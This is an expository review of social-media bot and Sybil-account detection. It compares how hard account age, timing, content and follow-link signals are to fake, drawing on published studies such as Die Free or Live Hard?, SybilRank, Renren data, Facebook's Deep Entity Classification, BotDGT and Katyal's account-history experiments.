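# Account age, posting patterns and content over time as evidence of bots, compared with follow and friendship links

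## How bots are detected and what makes a signal costly to fake

A bot on a social network is an account whose posts or other actions come wholly or largely from software. Some bots post earthquake alerts and say openly that they are automated. Others pose as people to spread spam and scams, inflate a product's apparent popularity, or make a political view look more common than it is. A bot operator is the person or group that controls such accounts. The platform, the company that runs the network and keeps its records, tries to find bots, and so do outside researchers. Both use detectors, programs that score accounts or groups of accounts for signs of automation. A signal is any measurable property that a detector treats as evidence.

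Bot operators learn which signals expose their accounts and change the accounts accordingly. The value of a signal therefore depends partly on its cost of faking, meaning the money, time and lost reach an operator bears to make it look human. One proposal is that signals that build up over time (an account's age, posting rhythm and past posts) cost more to fake than a snapshot of who follows whom. This is intuitive for account age, since no operator can go back and open an account in 2015. But an operator would have to fake these signals in quite different ways, so an argument that works for a creation date may fail for the hours at which an account posts.

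### What counts as a bot

Researchers have not settled on a definition of a bot. *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025), a literature review, collects definitions ranging from any automated account on a social network to semi-automatic agents with a specific purpose. Many accounts automate something, which makes it hard to draw a line. A newspaper's feed may post headlines automatically while an editor answers the replies, and many ordinary users schedule their posts. *Exploring social bots* (2024) defines a bot as an account "automated enough" to post or interact with others, but does not specify how much automation is enough.

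In a fully automated account, software chooses what to post and when. In a partly automated one, often called a cyborg in the literature, a person does some of the work. *Unpacking the Social Media Bot* (2018) traces the term to a 2010 definition, "bot-assisted human or human-assisted bot", and adds that nobody has made clear how much automation or human help it takes. It also reports that detectors of the time failed on cyborgs because any human involvement was enough to mislead them. *Social Bots* (2017) describes a similar result from an experiment with 30 bots on Twitter (now X). Software handled the bots' behaviour and people wrote their content, and existing detectors could not significantly distinguish them from human users. The researchers argued that this division of labour was the cheapest available at the time. That is no longer true, because large language models now let bots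 generate human-like profiles and text, as *Identifying social bots via heterogeneous motifs based on Naïve Bayes model* (2025) notes, and producing the content requires much less human work than it did in 2017.

Sybil accounts are multiple accounts that one party controls and passes off as separate people. The name comes from *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002), which showed that without a central authority to certify identities, such attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions. The paper is about peer-to-peer computer networks. Social platforms do have a central authority, but it usually opens an account for anyone who asks. Sybil accounts are not always bots, because paid workers can run them by hand. A single automated account that posts weather reports is a bot but not a Sybil account.

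Not all fake accounts are automated. *Thinking Taxonomically about Fake Accounts* (2020) distinguishes bots from sockpuppets, which are deceptive accounts that people run by hand. The features of one bot army can potentially help detect others, but the features of one sockpuppet do not help detect sockpuppets in general. A detector may also have evidence that accounts are automated without evidence that they are under common control, or the reverse.

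### The four kinds of signal

The first kind of evidence is links, the follows or friendships between accounts, which graph theory calls edges. The pattern of links at one moment, without the dates on which they formed, is the static graph structure. *TRACE-Bot* (2026) reviews early detectors and lists dense clustering and low reciprocity as the link patterns that marked bots. However, bots can also have unusually little clustering. Bots that follow one another are densely clustered, but a bot that follows strangers in bulk has contacts who do not know each other.

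Account history is the platform's record of an account over time, including when it was created and its past activity. Operators who open accounts in bulk and lose them to suspension tend to have young accounts.

Timing evidence includes the gaps between an account's posts, the hours it is active, the order in which it posts, replies and shares, and whether it acts in sync with other accounts. The early studies surveyed in *TRACE-Bot* used only activity levels and reached at most about 70% accuracy.

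Content signals come from what an account posts, such as repeated templates, a narrow vocabulary or a high share of web links. Ng and Carley (2025), in *What is a Social Media Bot?*, found that bots rely on cues that software can easily produce, such as extra hashtags and positive terms, while humans use cues that require understanding the conversation, such as replying within a thread.

Most detectors combine these kinds of evidence. Botometer, for years a standard research tool for Twitter, feeds more than 1,000 features into a model trained on labelled accounts. *Deterrence Effects of Social Media Interventions on Health Misinformation Dissemination* (2026) lists Botometer's six feature groups as user metadata, friends, content, sentiment, network and timing, which fit the four kinds above with some overlap. For instance, a follower count appears on the profile but counts links, and the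 speed at which an account has followed others is its number of follow links divided by its age.

### Scores, thresholds and false alarms

A small example is enough to calculate two numbers that recur in this field. It has ten accounts, two bots and eight humans, which matches the 20% share of bots that Ng and Carley report in chatter about global events. A detector gives the bots scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and the humans scores of 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1.

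ROC-AUC is the chance that the detector scores a random bot above a random human. The two bots and eight humans here form 16 bot-human pairs. The first bot outscores all eight humans and the second outscores seven, so the ROC-AUC is 15/16, or about 0.94. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect detector would give 1.

The false positive rate is the share of human accounts that the detector wrongly flags, and it depends on the threshold. If the detector flags every account scoring above 0.55, it catches both bots but also flags one human in eight, a false positive rate of 12.5%. If the threshold is 0.8, it flags no humans but misses one bot. The ROC-AUC is 0.94 in both cases.

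The share of flagged accounts that are human also depends on how common bots are. At the 0.55 threshold, one flagged account in three is human when bots make up 20% of accounts. If bots made up only 2%, the same detector would catch all 20 bots among 1,000 accounts but also flag about 122 humans, so six of every seven flagged accounts would be human.

Botometer scores run from 1 to 5 in one common version, and *Deterrence Effects of Social Media Interventions on Health Misinformation Dissemination* found that earlier studies set the threshold for a bot anywhere from 2.5 to 4. It therefore computed results at every step of 0.1 in that range. *Public Opinion Manipulation on Social Media* reports a ROC-AUC of 0.99 for Botometer's fourth version in the experimental setting, but warns that it still misclassifies some accounts, to a degree that depends on the training data. *Unmasking Social Bots*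 (2024) adds that different detectors may classify the same account differently.

A high ROC-AUC shows how well a detector separates bots from people, given how the bots behaved when the data was collected. To learn how hard a signal is to fake, a researcher has to change the bots' behavior and score them again, or reason about how much effort the change would take.

### Three reasons a signal may resist faking

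A signal may be hard to fake because the platform records it. An operator can type any name and biography into a profile but cannot edit the creation date, which the platform sets. *Account-history features for social bot detection* (Katyal, 2026) extends this to the rest of the dated record, which consists of past posts, past follows and the number of lists to which other users have added the account. The platform logs posting times accurately, but the operator chooses when to post. The record therefore prevents operators from rewriting an account's history afterwards, but they can still make the account behave like a person from the first day or take over an account whose history somebody else made. Katyal acknowledges both routes, describing "sleeper" bots that an operator builds up patiently and gray markets for aged accounts, which are created long before the operator puts them to use.

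A signal can be hard to fake because it depends on other people's cooperation. A bot operator can follow any number of strangers but cannot make them follow back, and has even less influence over whether those strangers follow each other. Link signals rely on this limit, which weakens when the operator can supply the other accounts, either by creating Sybil accounts or by paying a service that has a stock of accounts.

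Faking the signal may also defeat the operator's purpose. A spam account that sends a thousand messages a day looks nothing like a person, but if it slows to a human pace, it earns almost nothing. How far this protects a signal depends on what the operator wants. Someone who needs an account to post a single political message each evening loses nothing by keeping human hours. Even a spammer can restore the profit by spreading the thousand messages over a hundred accounts, but must then obtain those accounts and hide that they act together.

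A signal can have several of these protections or hardly any. Ordinary chatter between a bot's advertisements has almost none, since no platform vouches for it, nobody else has to cooperate, and it takes little away from the advertising. This is also why a signal isn't necessarily hard to fake just because it accumulated over time. A two-year-old creation date and two years of posts both took two years to accumulate, but the operator wrote every post. Katyal's set of 24 account-history features includes 13 that describe how complete the profile is and how the account's names are spelled, and the operator can set nearly all of those at will.

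### Putting a price on evasion

In *Die Free or Live Hard?* (2011), Yang, Harkreader and Gu tried to turn this kind of reasoning into a formula. They collected 485,721 Twitter accounts with more than 14 million posts and identified 2,060 spam accounts. An account counted as spam if more than a tenth of its collected posts linked to phishing or malware sites and a manual check confirmed it. Many such accounts ran on software, so the analysis also applies to bots, with the reservation that these operators all had the same goal of getting clicks on harmful links.

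For any feature F, their word for a signal, they define robustness as

R(F) = C(F) − P(F)

where C(F) is what the operator pays to evade the feature and P(F) is the profit from the spam that evasion makes possible. Costs come in three forms: money (mostly for followers), operations (posting, or following particular accounts) and time. Profit grows with the number of accounts the operator can follow and the number of spam posts that go out. If R(F) is large, evasion is a bad bargain and the feature is robust. If it is negative, evasion pays for itself.

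Their example is the ratio of accounts followed to followers. Spam accounts follow many people and attract few, so a detector can flag any account whose ratio exceeds a threshold T. An operator who wants to follow N accounts then needs N/T followers, and if followers cost c dollars each and following one account earns p dollars, the robustness is

R = (N/T) × c − N × p

Yang and colleagues found eight websites selling followers at $0.0049 to $0.0490 each. If the threshold T is 1, so that followers must match followings, an operator who wants to follow 1,000 accounts needs 1,000 followers, which cost between $4.90 and $49.00. Evasion is profitable when following one more account brings in more than about half a cent at the cheapest seller, or about five cents at the most expensive. A looser threshold of 2 halves the cost. Twitter at the time also capped an account at 2,000 followings unless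 it had the followers to match. The paper puts the price of getting past this cap at $50, which is about what 2,000 followers cost at the average listed price.

Content features are easier to fake. If a detector flags accounts with web links in more than a tenth of their posts, an operator with 100 harmful links to send has to publish 1,000 posts to avoid being flagged. Software writes the other 900 at almost no cost.

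The formula is less quantitative than its arithmetic suggests. Nobody measured p, and the argument is only that the profit from a followed account is much larger than a few cents. The profit term disappears for features that count mutual follows, so the quantities for different features are not on one scale. P(F) is the profit of the whole spam operation, and the formula has no rule for dividing it among the features an operator must evade at once. The final ratings of low, medium and high are therefore judgements that the formula helps to organise, not computed scores. No experiment had operators try to evade the detector to see which features failed.

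### The ranking of 24 features

Here is the full ranking from the longer technical-report version of *Die Free or Live Hard?*. In it, "API" means posts that Twitter labelled as coming from unregistered third-party software, a rough marker of automation.

| Rating | Feature | Group | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Account age | Profile | Time since the account's creation |
| High | Betweenness centrality | Graph | How often the shortest chain of follows between two other accounts runs through this one |
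| High | Local clustering coefficient | Graph | Share of the possible links among the account's neighbours that exist |
| High | Followings to median neighbours' followers | Neighbour | Number of accounts followed, divided by the median follower count of those accounts |
| Medium | Following-to-follower ratio | Profile | Accounts followed per follower |
| Medium | Reputation score | Profile | Followers as a share of followers plus followings |
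| Medium | Two-way link ratio | Graph | Share of followed accounts that follow back |
| Medium | API ratio | Automation | Share of posts with the API label |
| Medium | API URL ratio | Automation | Share of API posts that contain a web link |
| Medium | API tweet similarity | Automation | How alike the API posts are |
| Low | Number of followers | Profile | Count |
| Low | Number of followings | Profile | Count |
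| Low | Number of tweets | Profile | Count |
| Low | URL ratio | Content | Share of posts with a web link |
| Low | Unique URL ratio | Content | The same idea, for distinct links |
| Low | Hashtag ratio | Content | Use of hashtags |
| Low | Reply ratio | Content | Use of replies to other accounts |
| Low | Tweet similarity | Content | How alike the posts are |
| Low | Duplicate tweet count | Content | Number of repeated posts |
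| Low | Number of two-way links | Graph | Count of mutual follows |
| Low | Average neighbours' followers | Neighbour | Mean follower count of the accounts followed |
| Low | Average neighbours' tweets | Neighbour | Mean number of posts by the accounts followed |
| Low | Following rate | Timing | Accounts followed, divided by account age |
| Low | Tweet rate | Timing | Speed of posting |

Four signals are rated high, six medium and fourteen low. These ratings fit poorly with the claim that signals accumulated over time beat a snapshot of links. Only one high rating goes to a signal from account history, while both timing features and all six content features are rated low. The other three high ratings go to features of the link graph or of an account's neighbours, all of which a detector can calculate from a snapshot.

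Link features are not consistently harder to fake than time features either, since they appear at all three levels. Plain counts of followers and followings are at the lowest level because, as the price list shows, they are cheap to buy. Features mostly rate low if the operator can change the number alone or buy the change cheaply, and high if the number depends on the platform's clock or on the behaviour of people the operator can't control. The neighbour features that use a mean and a median show the difference. An operator can raise the mean by following a few celebrities, but raising the median requires popular accounts to make up about half of all followings, which ruins the business of a spammer who follows thousands of potential victims.

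The low ratings for the two timing features are somewhat doubtful. Yang and colleagues concede that an operator who slows down may lose profit, but they rate these features low because slowing down has no direct cost and is entirely under the operator's control. Yet they count lost profit as a reason to rate the median-based neighbour feature high. If lost profit counts there, it should count for timing too, by an amount that depends on how much volume the operator needs. Both timing features are also plain averages that don't capture the order of actions or synchrony between accounts, so the low ratings don't apply to those signals.

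The high ratings for graph features depend on the assumption that spammers follow people blindly. The report acknowledges that an informed operator could choose whom to follow so that clustering and betweenness look normal, but argues that this would take time and skill and would limit the number of victims. This repeats the purpose argument and has the same weakness, since an operator who needs few victims is hardly limited. Later attacks on link-based detectors challenged the assumption more directly.

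### How firm is the rating for account age?

The argument for rating account age as hard to fake is that an operator cannot change an account's creation date, and that obtaining a specific old account instead would be very expensive. The first claim is sound. For the second, Yang and colleagues offer one figure, a bid of $1,550 for an account that steadily had more than 1,390 followers, and they cite a web page from April 2008.

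The bid was probably for the Twitter account that Andrew Baron, founder of the video blog Rocketboom, put up for auction on eBay. The month and the number of followers both fit. *Bidding On A Twitter Account* (Shah, 2008), written by the high bidder at that moment, reports more than 1,400 followers at the time of listing and over 1,600 a few days later. If this is the right auction, no sale took place. The blog of Cetis (2008), a British educational technology centre, reports that Baron ended the auction early and kept the account, and *CNN/Twitter Buy Marks Need for Business Plan* (Sutherland, 2009) reports that the sale was halted after a week.

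More importantly, the bidders seem to have wanted a real audience and some publicity, neither of which an operator needs to make an account look old. Shah compares the account to a blog with a readership and never mentions its age. Twitter had existed for only about two years, so no account on it was old. The bid works out at about $1.12 per follower, against a nickel or less on the follower websites. We therefore can't infer the price of age from the bid, and the high rating for age rests on the first step of the argument and a guess about the second. Prices from markets where sellers offer old accounts in bulk would be the relevant evidence.

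### What the journal version changed

The ranking exists in three versions that differ slightly. The shorter conference version of *Die Free or Live Hard?* rates the following-to-follower ratio and the reputation score low instead of medium, for totals of sixteen low, four medium and four high. Low seems the better rating, since a thousand followers cost $5 to $49. *Empirical Evaluation and New Design for Fighting Evolving Twitter Spammers* (Yang, Harkreader and Gu, 2013) returns both to medium and adds a twenty-fifth feature, the share of typical spam words, rated low. Its table has fifteen low, six medium and four high, although its introduction still gives 24 features and the conference paper's totals.

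Every version gives the same four features the high rating and ranks content and timing lowest. The argument for age is also unchanged, including the $1,550 bid. Yang and colleagues become more candid about the method, calling the model a "first attempt" and listing what a proper version would need, including measures of spammers' economic profit and of what losing a working account costs them.

The journal version also ranks the 18 features in the team's own detector by how well each separated spam accounts from the rest at the time, using three statistical measures. It notes that these ranks have no bearing on robustness. Some of the easiest features to fake were among the most useful. The unique URL ratio, which has a low robustness rating, came first on one measure and fifth on the other two. Account age ranked reasonably well, at first, eighth and seventh. The ratio of followings to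 median neighbours' followers, one of the four features that should be hardest to fake, came seventeenth, seventeenth and sixteenth.

Adding the paper's ten new features to eight existing ones still raised the share of spam accounts caught by a random forest, a standard classifier that pools many decision trees, from 73.7% to 84.8%, and cut the false positive rate from 1.3% to 0.4%. Three of the ten are rated highly robust and three are rated low, and the paper does not report how much each group contributed to the gain. A detector with the same features flagged 70 accounts in a new sample of 3,500. Manual checks found that 37 of them posted spam, 25 looked like aggressive advertisers, and 8 were merely odd, six of them because they kept tweeting about a single topic.

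## How detectors use links and how bots acquire them

The link features that the 2011 ranking rated hardest to fake rest on the idea that an operator can connect bots to one another in any pattern but needs other people's cooperation for links to real accounts. Computer scientists had been building Sybil defences on this asymmetry since 2006.

### Random walks between real and fake accounts

*Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (Yang, Wilson and colleagues, 2011) describes two assumptions shared by SybilGuard, one of the earliest link-based detectors, and its successors SybilLimit and SybilInfer. The first is that operators link their fake accounts to one another, because an account with friends looks more legitimate. The second is that real users mostly refuse strangers, so the fakes have few links to them. If both hold, the network divides into a real region and a fake region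 joined by only a few links, and a detector can look for that narrow connection.

A detector can use a random walk, which starts at one account, follows one of its links at random to another account, and repeats. The chance that a walk leaves a region of fake accounts depends on how many of the region's links lead to real users. A link between two fakes has both endpoints in the region, while a link to a real user has only one. Suppose the region contains 10,000 link endpoints, 10 of which belong to links to real users. Each step picks an endpoint more or less at random, so the chance of leaving is 10/10,000, or 0.1%, and a walk stays for about 1,000 steps on average. If 2,000 of the endpoints belong to links to real users, the chance of leaving is 20% and a walk stays for about five steps.

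A detector can also start the walk from accounts it knows to be real. Suppose the real region has a million link endpoints and the fakes hold about 1% of all endpoints, so a very long walk would spend about 1% of its time on fake accounts. With 10 links between the regions, each step from the real region has a 0.001% chance of crossing, and the chance of being on a fake account after 20 steps is about 0.02%. That is about a fiftieth of the long-run share, and the detector can use this gap to identify the fakes. With 2,000 links between the regions, the chance after 20 steps is already about 1%, so the detector can't distinguish the fakes this way.

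The walk has to be long enough to spread over all the real users and short enough not to leak into the fake region. SybilGuard assumes that real social networks are "fast mixing", meaning that a short walk can get almost anywhere. Xu, Goossen and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Entity Classification*, a paper on a detector at Facebook, object that nobody has confirmed this for real networks, and that SybilGuard can let in many Sybil accounts anyway. If the assumption fails, real users can be mistaken for fake ones. For example, a small, inward-looking community, such as speakers of a minority language, might have few links to everyone else and look like a fake region.

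Still, the method has worked in practice. SybilRank uses short random walks to rank every account on a network by how likely it is to be fake. *Aiding the detection of fake accounts in large scale social online services* (Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues, 2012) describes a test at Tuenti, then the largest social network in Spain. About 90% of the 200,000 accounts that SybilRank ranked most suspect deserved suspension, whereas only about 5% of the accounts that Tuenti inspected because of user reports were fake. SybilRank also needed little hardware. According to Blogthinkbig's *Social networking holds the key to preventing dangerous Sybil attacks*, 11 ordinary rented machines could process a network of 160 million accounts in 33 hours.

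However, the 90% figure covers only the accounts ranked most suspicious. A fake account with many real friends would have ranked among the real users, so this test would have missed it.

### Sybil accounts on Renren

Renren, then the largest social network in China with 120 million users, worked much like Facebook. It gave Yang, Wilson and colleagues access to its records, including the dates when friendships formed. They studied about 660,000 Sybil accounts that Renren had banned between 2008 and February 2011 to see whether the accounts formed the tight clusters that the defences look for.

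About 80% of the Sybil accounts had no friendship with any other Sybil account. The rest formed 7,094 separate groups, 98% of them with fewer than ten members. The largest group had 63,541 accounts, with 134,941 links among themselves and 9,848,881 links to real users. A random walk can follow an internal link from either end, so each internal link counts twice. A walk in this group therefore has about a 97% chance of leaving at each step, while the defences work only if that chance is close to zero. Every group had more links to real users than among its own members.

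The dates showed that even the links between Sybils were mostly accidental. An operator who wanted accounts to make each other look genuine would link them first and approach strangers later. But in a sample of 1,000 accounts from the largest group, all but a handful had linked to other Sybils at more or less random points in their lives. The researchers think operators used software that sought out popular users. Successful Sybil accounts are popular, and Sybil accounts accept almost every request they get, so they occasionally befriended each other by mistake.

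The assumption about real users held up better than the one about clusters, but not well enough for the defences to work. Real users accepted only 26% of friend requests from Sybils, compared with 79% of those from normal users. Even at that rate, an operator can get an account 100 friends by using software to send about 385 requests. The number of links to real people is limited only by how many requests the platform allows.

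The study's sample contains only accounts that Renren caught. About 100,000 of them came from a detector that the researchers built, which flags an account if its friends do not know each other. It might have missed tight rings of Sybils, whose members are friends with each other. The other 560,000 came from Renren's older methods, which may also have missed some kinds of Sybils. The study therefore shows that a very large number of Sybil accounts operated without rings, but it doesn't show how many rings went undetected.

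The researchers' own detector also used links, but differently. It measured how often an account sent friend requests, what share of them people accepted, and how densely its first 50 friends were linked to one another. This clustering averaged 0.0386 for real users and 0.0006 for Sybils. On a test set of 1,000 accounts of each kind, simple thresholds on the three measures caught 98.7% of the Sybils and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the real users. On a network of 120 million people, that error rate would wrongly flag 600,000, so a platform has to set its thresholds carefully.

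Only the clustering measure could come from a static graph. A refused request leaves no link, and the speed of sending can't be measured without dates. An outside researcher who downloads a list of friendships can measure neither, while the platform has a log of every request. *Friend or Faux* (2020) describes SybilEdge, a related method that Facebook developed later, which uses differences in how people respond to requests from fake accounts and from real users. It reached a ROC-AUC above 0.9 on new accounts that had sent only a few requests, and it still performed well when the researchers varied how the fake accounts chose their targets.

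### Strangers' friend requests on Facebook

The Renren accounts belonged to real operators, who were mostly advertising. In an experiment reported in *The Socialbot Network* (2011), Boshmaf, Muslukhov and colleagues ran 102 automated accounts on Facebook for eight weeks, with approval from their university's research ethics board, and recorded who accepted the accounts' friend requests.

In the first stage, the accounts sent friend requests to 5,053 random users, and 976 (19.3%) accepted. Female profiles had a higher acceptance rate (22.3%) than male profiles (15.9%), and users who already had many friends accepted more often. In the second stage, the accounts sent requests to 3,517 friends of their new friends, and 1,921 (54.6%) accepted. The rate rose with the number of mutual friends, up to 80%. The paper's reported total of 3,055 acceptances is 158 more than the sum of the two stages.

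Links to real people get easier to make as an account collects them. Each of the first few takes about five requests, and after that every new friend makes that friend's contacts more likely to accept a request. Befriending friends of friends also weakens the clustering measure that worked so well on Renren, because the account ends up with friends who are linked to each other. The Sybils on Renren had befriended strangers who did not know each other.

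Facebook blocked only 20 of the 102 accounts, all because users had flagged them as spam. Boshmaf and colleagues concluded that any defence is unsafe if it assumes that fakes cannot have many links to real users. I would discount this result a little for real bots, since the experimental accounts did not try to sell or promote anything, which gave people less reason to report them than to report a spammer. The acceptance rates also date from 2011, when Facebook users may have been more trusting of strangers. But no plausible correction would reduce the number of links to real users to the handful that SybilGuard requires.

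A link-based defence can also adapt to bots that have befriended real users. Boshmaf later worked on Íntegro, which starts by predicting which real users are likely to befriend fakes. According to *Integro*, the system gives these users' links much less weight, so a random walk from a known real account rarely crosses into the fake region even if many links lead there. The prediction only has to be better than guessing. Boshmaf (2016) reports that at Tuenti Íntegro had up to ten times the precision of SybilRank, where precision is the share of flagged accounts that are fake. Since precision cannot exceed 100%, SybilRank's must have been 10% or less in at least part of that comparison, far below the 90% of the earlier trial. A random walk's performance evidently depends a lot on which accounts it ranks and when.

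### How a graph neural network classifies an account

The random-walk defences use only links. Liu, Li and colleagues point out in *BotCF* (2025) that such methods fail once bots have enough links to normal users. Many recent research detectors therefore use a graph neural network, which classifies an account by combining its own features with those of the accounts it is linked to.

1. The detector turns each account into numbers. A language model encodes the biography and posts, and figures such as the follower count go in directly.
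2. A small neural network merges these numbers into a single list of fixed length, called a vector.
3. The detector updates each account's vector by mixing in the vectors of its neighbours.
4. It repeats the mixing, usually once or a few times. After two rounds, an account's vector also carries information about its neighbours' neighbours.
5. A final layer converts the vector into a probability that the account is a bot. During training, the detector compares these probabilities with the labels of known bots and humans and adjusts the weights in all the steps to reduce its errors.

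One common way to write the mixing in step 3 is

new vector of account i = σ( Σⱼ αᵢⱼ · W · hⱼ )

where hⱼ is the vector of neighbour j, W is a table of learned weights, σ is a simple non-linear function, and αᵢⱼ is the share of attention that account i gives to neighbour j. The simplest networks give all neighbours equal shares. Others compute a score for each neighbour and turn the scores into shares that add up to 1, so that three neighbours with scores of 2, 0 and 0 would get shares of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. BotRGCN, a detector that recurs in the results below, also learns separate weights for accounts that a user follows and accounts that follow the user.

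Suppose each vector is a single number from 0 for human-looking to 1 for bot-looking, and the network takes a plain average. A bot with a convincing profile scores 0.2 on its own. If it is linked to three cruder bots with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the average of the four is 0.65 and the bot looks suspicious. If it is also linked to five humans who score 0.1 each, the average of the nine falls to about 0.34. Averaging can therefore expose a bot through its links to other bots or hide it through its links to humans.

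### What the benchmarks show

Links help detectors on the standard test collections. He, Yang and colleagues, in *Dynamicity-aware Social Bot Detection with Dynamic Graph Transformers* (2024), compared detectors on TwiBot-20 and TwiBot-22, two sets of labelled Twitter accounts. On TwiBot-20, the best of five detectors without a graph neural network classified 79.5% of accounts correctly, while four existing graph-based detectors classified between 83.5% and 86.5% correctly.

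TwiBot-22 is larger and harder. BotRGCN classified 79% of its accounts correctly, and 72% of those it flagged were bots, but it found only 46% of the bots. These figures imply that about 30% of the test accounts were bots. A detector that labelled every account human would therefore have been right about 70% of the time, only about 9 points less than BotRGCN.

Mukherjee, Alom and colleagues (2026) report in *BOCLOAK* that BotRGCN missed about 81.5% of the TwiBot-22 bots that had at least one human follower, compared with 54% of all bots in another team's test. The gap of about 27 points is large, but it is a correlation. Bots that attract human followers probably also have better profiles and posts, so we can't tell how many of them would have escaped detection without those followers.

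Bu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Individual Mimicry*, found that BotRGCN's accuracy fell from 87.5% to 72.4% when 1,000 simulated bots formed links and interactions that resembled a human network. Half of the accounts in this test were bots, so guessing would give 50%. The bots built the network among themselves, and no real person had to follow any of them back. The test therefore represents an operator with enough accounts to supply both ends of every link. SybilGuard was designed for a similar situation. If a group of bots like this has few links to real users, a random walk might find it even though the neural network does not.

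### Followers and neighbours that an operator does not control

Mukherjee and colleagues assume in their model of the adversary that a bot cannot force a human to follow it back. This rule limits only the follows a bot receives from humans, but a graph neural network also uses the links that the bot creates itself, which it can add at will. A detector that gave more weight to an account's followers than to the accounts it follows would benefit more from the rule, but it would also make bought followers more useful to the operator.

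Facebook's Deep Entity Classification relies on a related limit on what operators control. Xu and colleagues argue that an operator controls how many friend requests an account sends, but not how many its friends send. The system therefore describes an account mainly by summarising the properties and behaviour of its direct and indirect neighbours, which produces more than 20,000 features per account.

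A made-up example shows how much work it takes to change such a feature. Suppose an account has 100 friends who send nine friend requests a month on average, and the operator wants to bring this down to five. One way is to add 100 friends who send only one request a month, since (100 × 9 + 100 × 1) / 200 = 5. At Renren's acceptance rate of 26%, the operator would have to send about 385 requests and would get 285 refusals, which are themselves a warning sign. Xu and colleagues make the same argument about side effects. This is only one feature out of 20,000, although many of them must change together.

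Training such a system takes many labelled accounts, and human reviewers can label only a few. Facebook solved this in two stages. A neural network first learns from many rough labels that simple rules produce automatically. A second model then learns from the small set of careful human labels, using the condensed description of each account that the first model produced.

When the paper appeared, the system had run on Facebook for more than two years and had led to action against hundreds of millions of accounts. The team estimates that it reduced the number of abusive accounts by about 27% beyond what other methods had caught, and saw no sign that operators had adapted to the features. This is the strongest evidence in favour of links, because it comes from a live platform where adversaries had strong reasons to evade detection.

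However, "abusive" covers hijacked accounts and fakes run by hand as well as bots. The 27% is inferred from the number of accounts removed and an estimate of how many remained, and it implies that this system also missed nearly three-quarters of the accounts that other systems had missed. The features also combine links with neighbours' behaviour over time, so their success is weak evidence about the value of friendship links alone.

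Most fake accounts are removed when they have barely any links to analyse. In the slides for their talk, Xu and colleagues report that Facebook took down 1.3 billion abusive accounts in the last quarter of 2020, most of them within minutes of registration. Detectors that use an account's neighbours deal with the much smaller number that survive the first checks.

### Adding time to the graph

Detectors can use links and time together, and Facebook has done so in more than one system. *TIES* (2020) describes a model that combines an account's position in the graph with the sequence of its interactions, and applies it to fake accounts, misinformation and the risk of unpaid advertising bills. The Renren detector also combined links and time, by using dated friend requests.

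BotDGT, a detector from He and colleagues, adds time to a graph neural network. They reason that a bot may have disguised its current links but that its earlier ones can still reveal it. BotDGT splits the network's history into snapshots and runs the mixing steps on each one separately, giving every account one vector per snapshot. It adds to each vector a code for the snapshot's place in the sequence, the account's clustering at the time, and the share of accounts it followed that followed it back. A second attention step then combines the vectors, with each snapshot drawing only on itself and earlier ones, and a final layer classifies the account.

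Suppose a bot had a clustering coefficient of 0.01 in 2015, because its neighbours had almost no links to one another, and has since reached 0.30 by joining a group of friends. A static detector uses only the 0.30, which looks human. BotDGT uses both figures and can learn that such a jump is more common among bots.

BotDGT's time component improves detection modestly. Without it, accuracy on TwiBot-20 fell from 87.25% to 85.72%. On TwiBot-22, the F1 score, which combines the share of bots found with the share of flagged accounts that are bots, fell from 58.15 to 55.23. When the researchers added the component to four existing detectors, all four found more bots on both collections. However, some of the accuracy improvements were no larger than the variation between runs, and one detector became slightly less accurate on TwiBot-20 because it flagged more humans as bots. Even with the time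 component, BotDGT missed more than half of the bots in TwiBot-22.

BotDGT worked best with snapshots a year apart. Shorter intervals gave worse results, perhaps because short-term changes in the network are mostly noise. This suggests that the useful information lies in slow changes over several years, which young accounts have not had time for. BotDGT is therefore likely to help most with old bots that changed their behaviour, and least with new accounts that had human-looking links from the start. He and colleagues tested it on bots whose operators had never had to evade it, so the experiments measure how much the history of links adds to detection, but not how hard that history would be to fake.

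## Account age and the dates a platform records

BotDGT requires data on when links formed across a whole network. An account's creation date is a much simpler piece of history, which the platform records when somebody opens the account. Twitter used to give outside researchers this date with the rest of the profile, so a detector could use it without access to the company's logs.

Surveys of bot detection often group the creation date with names, biographies and follower counts as "metadata". *Identifying social bots via heterogeneous motifs based on Naïve Bayes model* lists a short account lifespan among the early warning signs. Its point that language models can generate profiles applies to biographies but not to creation dates. The entries in a profile differ a lot in who controls them:

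| Entry | Who determines it | What a bot operator can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Name, biography, location, photo | The operator | Change it at any time |
| Number of posts, likes and accounts followed | The operator, by acting | Raise it at will |
| Number of followers and list memberships | Other accounts | Buy them or supply them from other bots |
| Verified badge | The platform | Pay for it, on X since late 2022 |
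| Creation date | The platform | Nothing, except use a different account |

*TRACE-Bot* warns that bots easily evade fixed rules on static features. For a creation date, that means using an account that is already old.

### Age and the rates that divide by it

Many detectors use account age mainly to calculate rates, such as posts per day. An account with 5,000 posts has averaged 50 a day if it is 100 days old and 5 a day if it is 1,000 days old. The platform fixes the account's age, but the operator decides how many posts to make, so the posting rate is about as easy to fake as the posting itself.

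An old account can help a bot operator hide a burst of posts. Suppose an account is silent for ten years and then publishes 10,000 posts in a month, or about 333 a day. Its lifetime average is still under three posts a day, which looks human. A detector that divides total posts by account age would miss the burst, which would show up in daily counts.

An old creation date is stronger evidence that an account is human than a recent one is that it is a bot, provided that old accounts are hard for bot operators to get. Every human account was new once, so a detector that treats new accounts as suspicious will also flag human newcomers.

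### Katyal's comparison of history and content

Katyal ran the most direct recent test of account history, using 2,432 Twitter accounts collected in 2017 and 2018. Human reviewers had examined the profiles and labelled 1,045 as bots and 1,387 as humans. Katyal trained one detector on 24 account-history features, one on 12 content features and one on all 36. A random forest gave the best results.

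In five-fold cross-validation, which tests a detector on each fifth of the accounts after training it on the rest, history alone reached a ROC-AUC of 0.977, compared with 0.830 for content alone and 0.981 for the two combined. On a separate test set of 730 accounts, the history detector wrongly flagged 3.4% of humans and missed 11.8% of bots, while the content detector wrongly flagged 13.0% of humans and missed 32.2% of bots.

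Katyal then changed the content side of the test set in two ways without retraining the detectors. One alteration edited the bots' posts so that surface features such as links and hashtags matched those of human posts. The other replaced the bots' content measurements with values drawn from the human range. The ROC-AUCs were:

| Detector | Original test set | Edited posts | Replaced measurements |
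|---|---|---|---|
| History only | 0.981 | 0.981 | 0.981 |
| Content only | 0.842 | 0.785 | 0.466 |
| Both | 0.984 | 0.984 | 0.978 |

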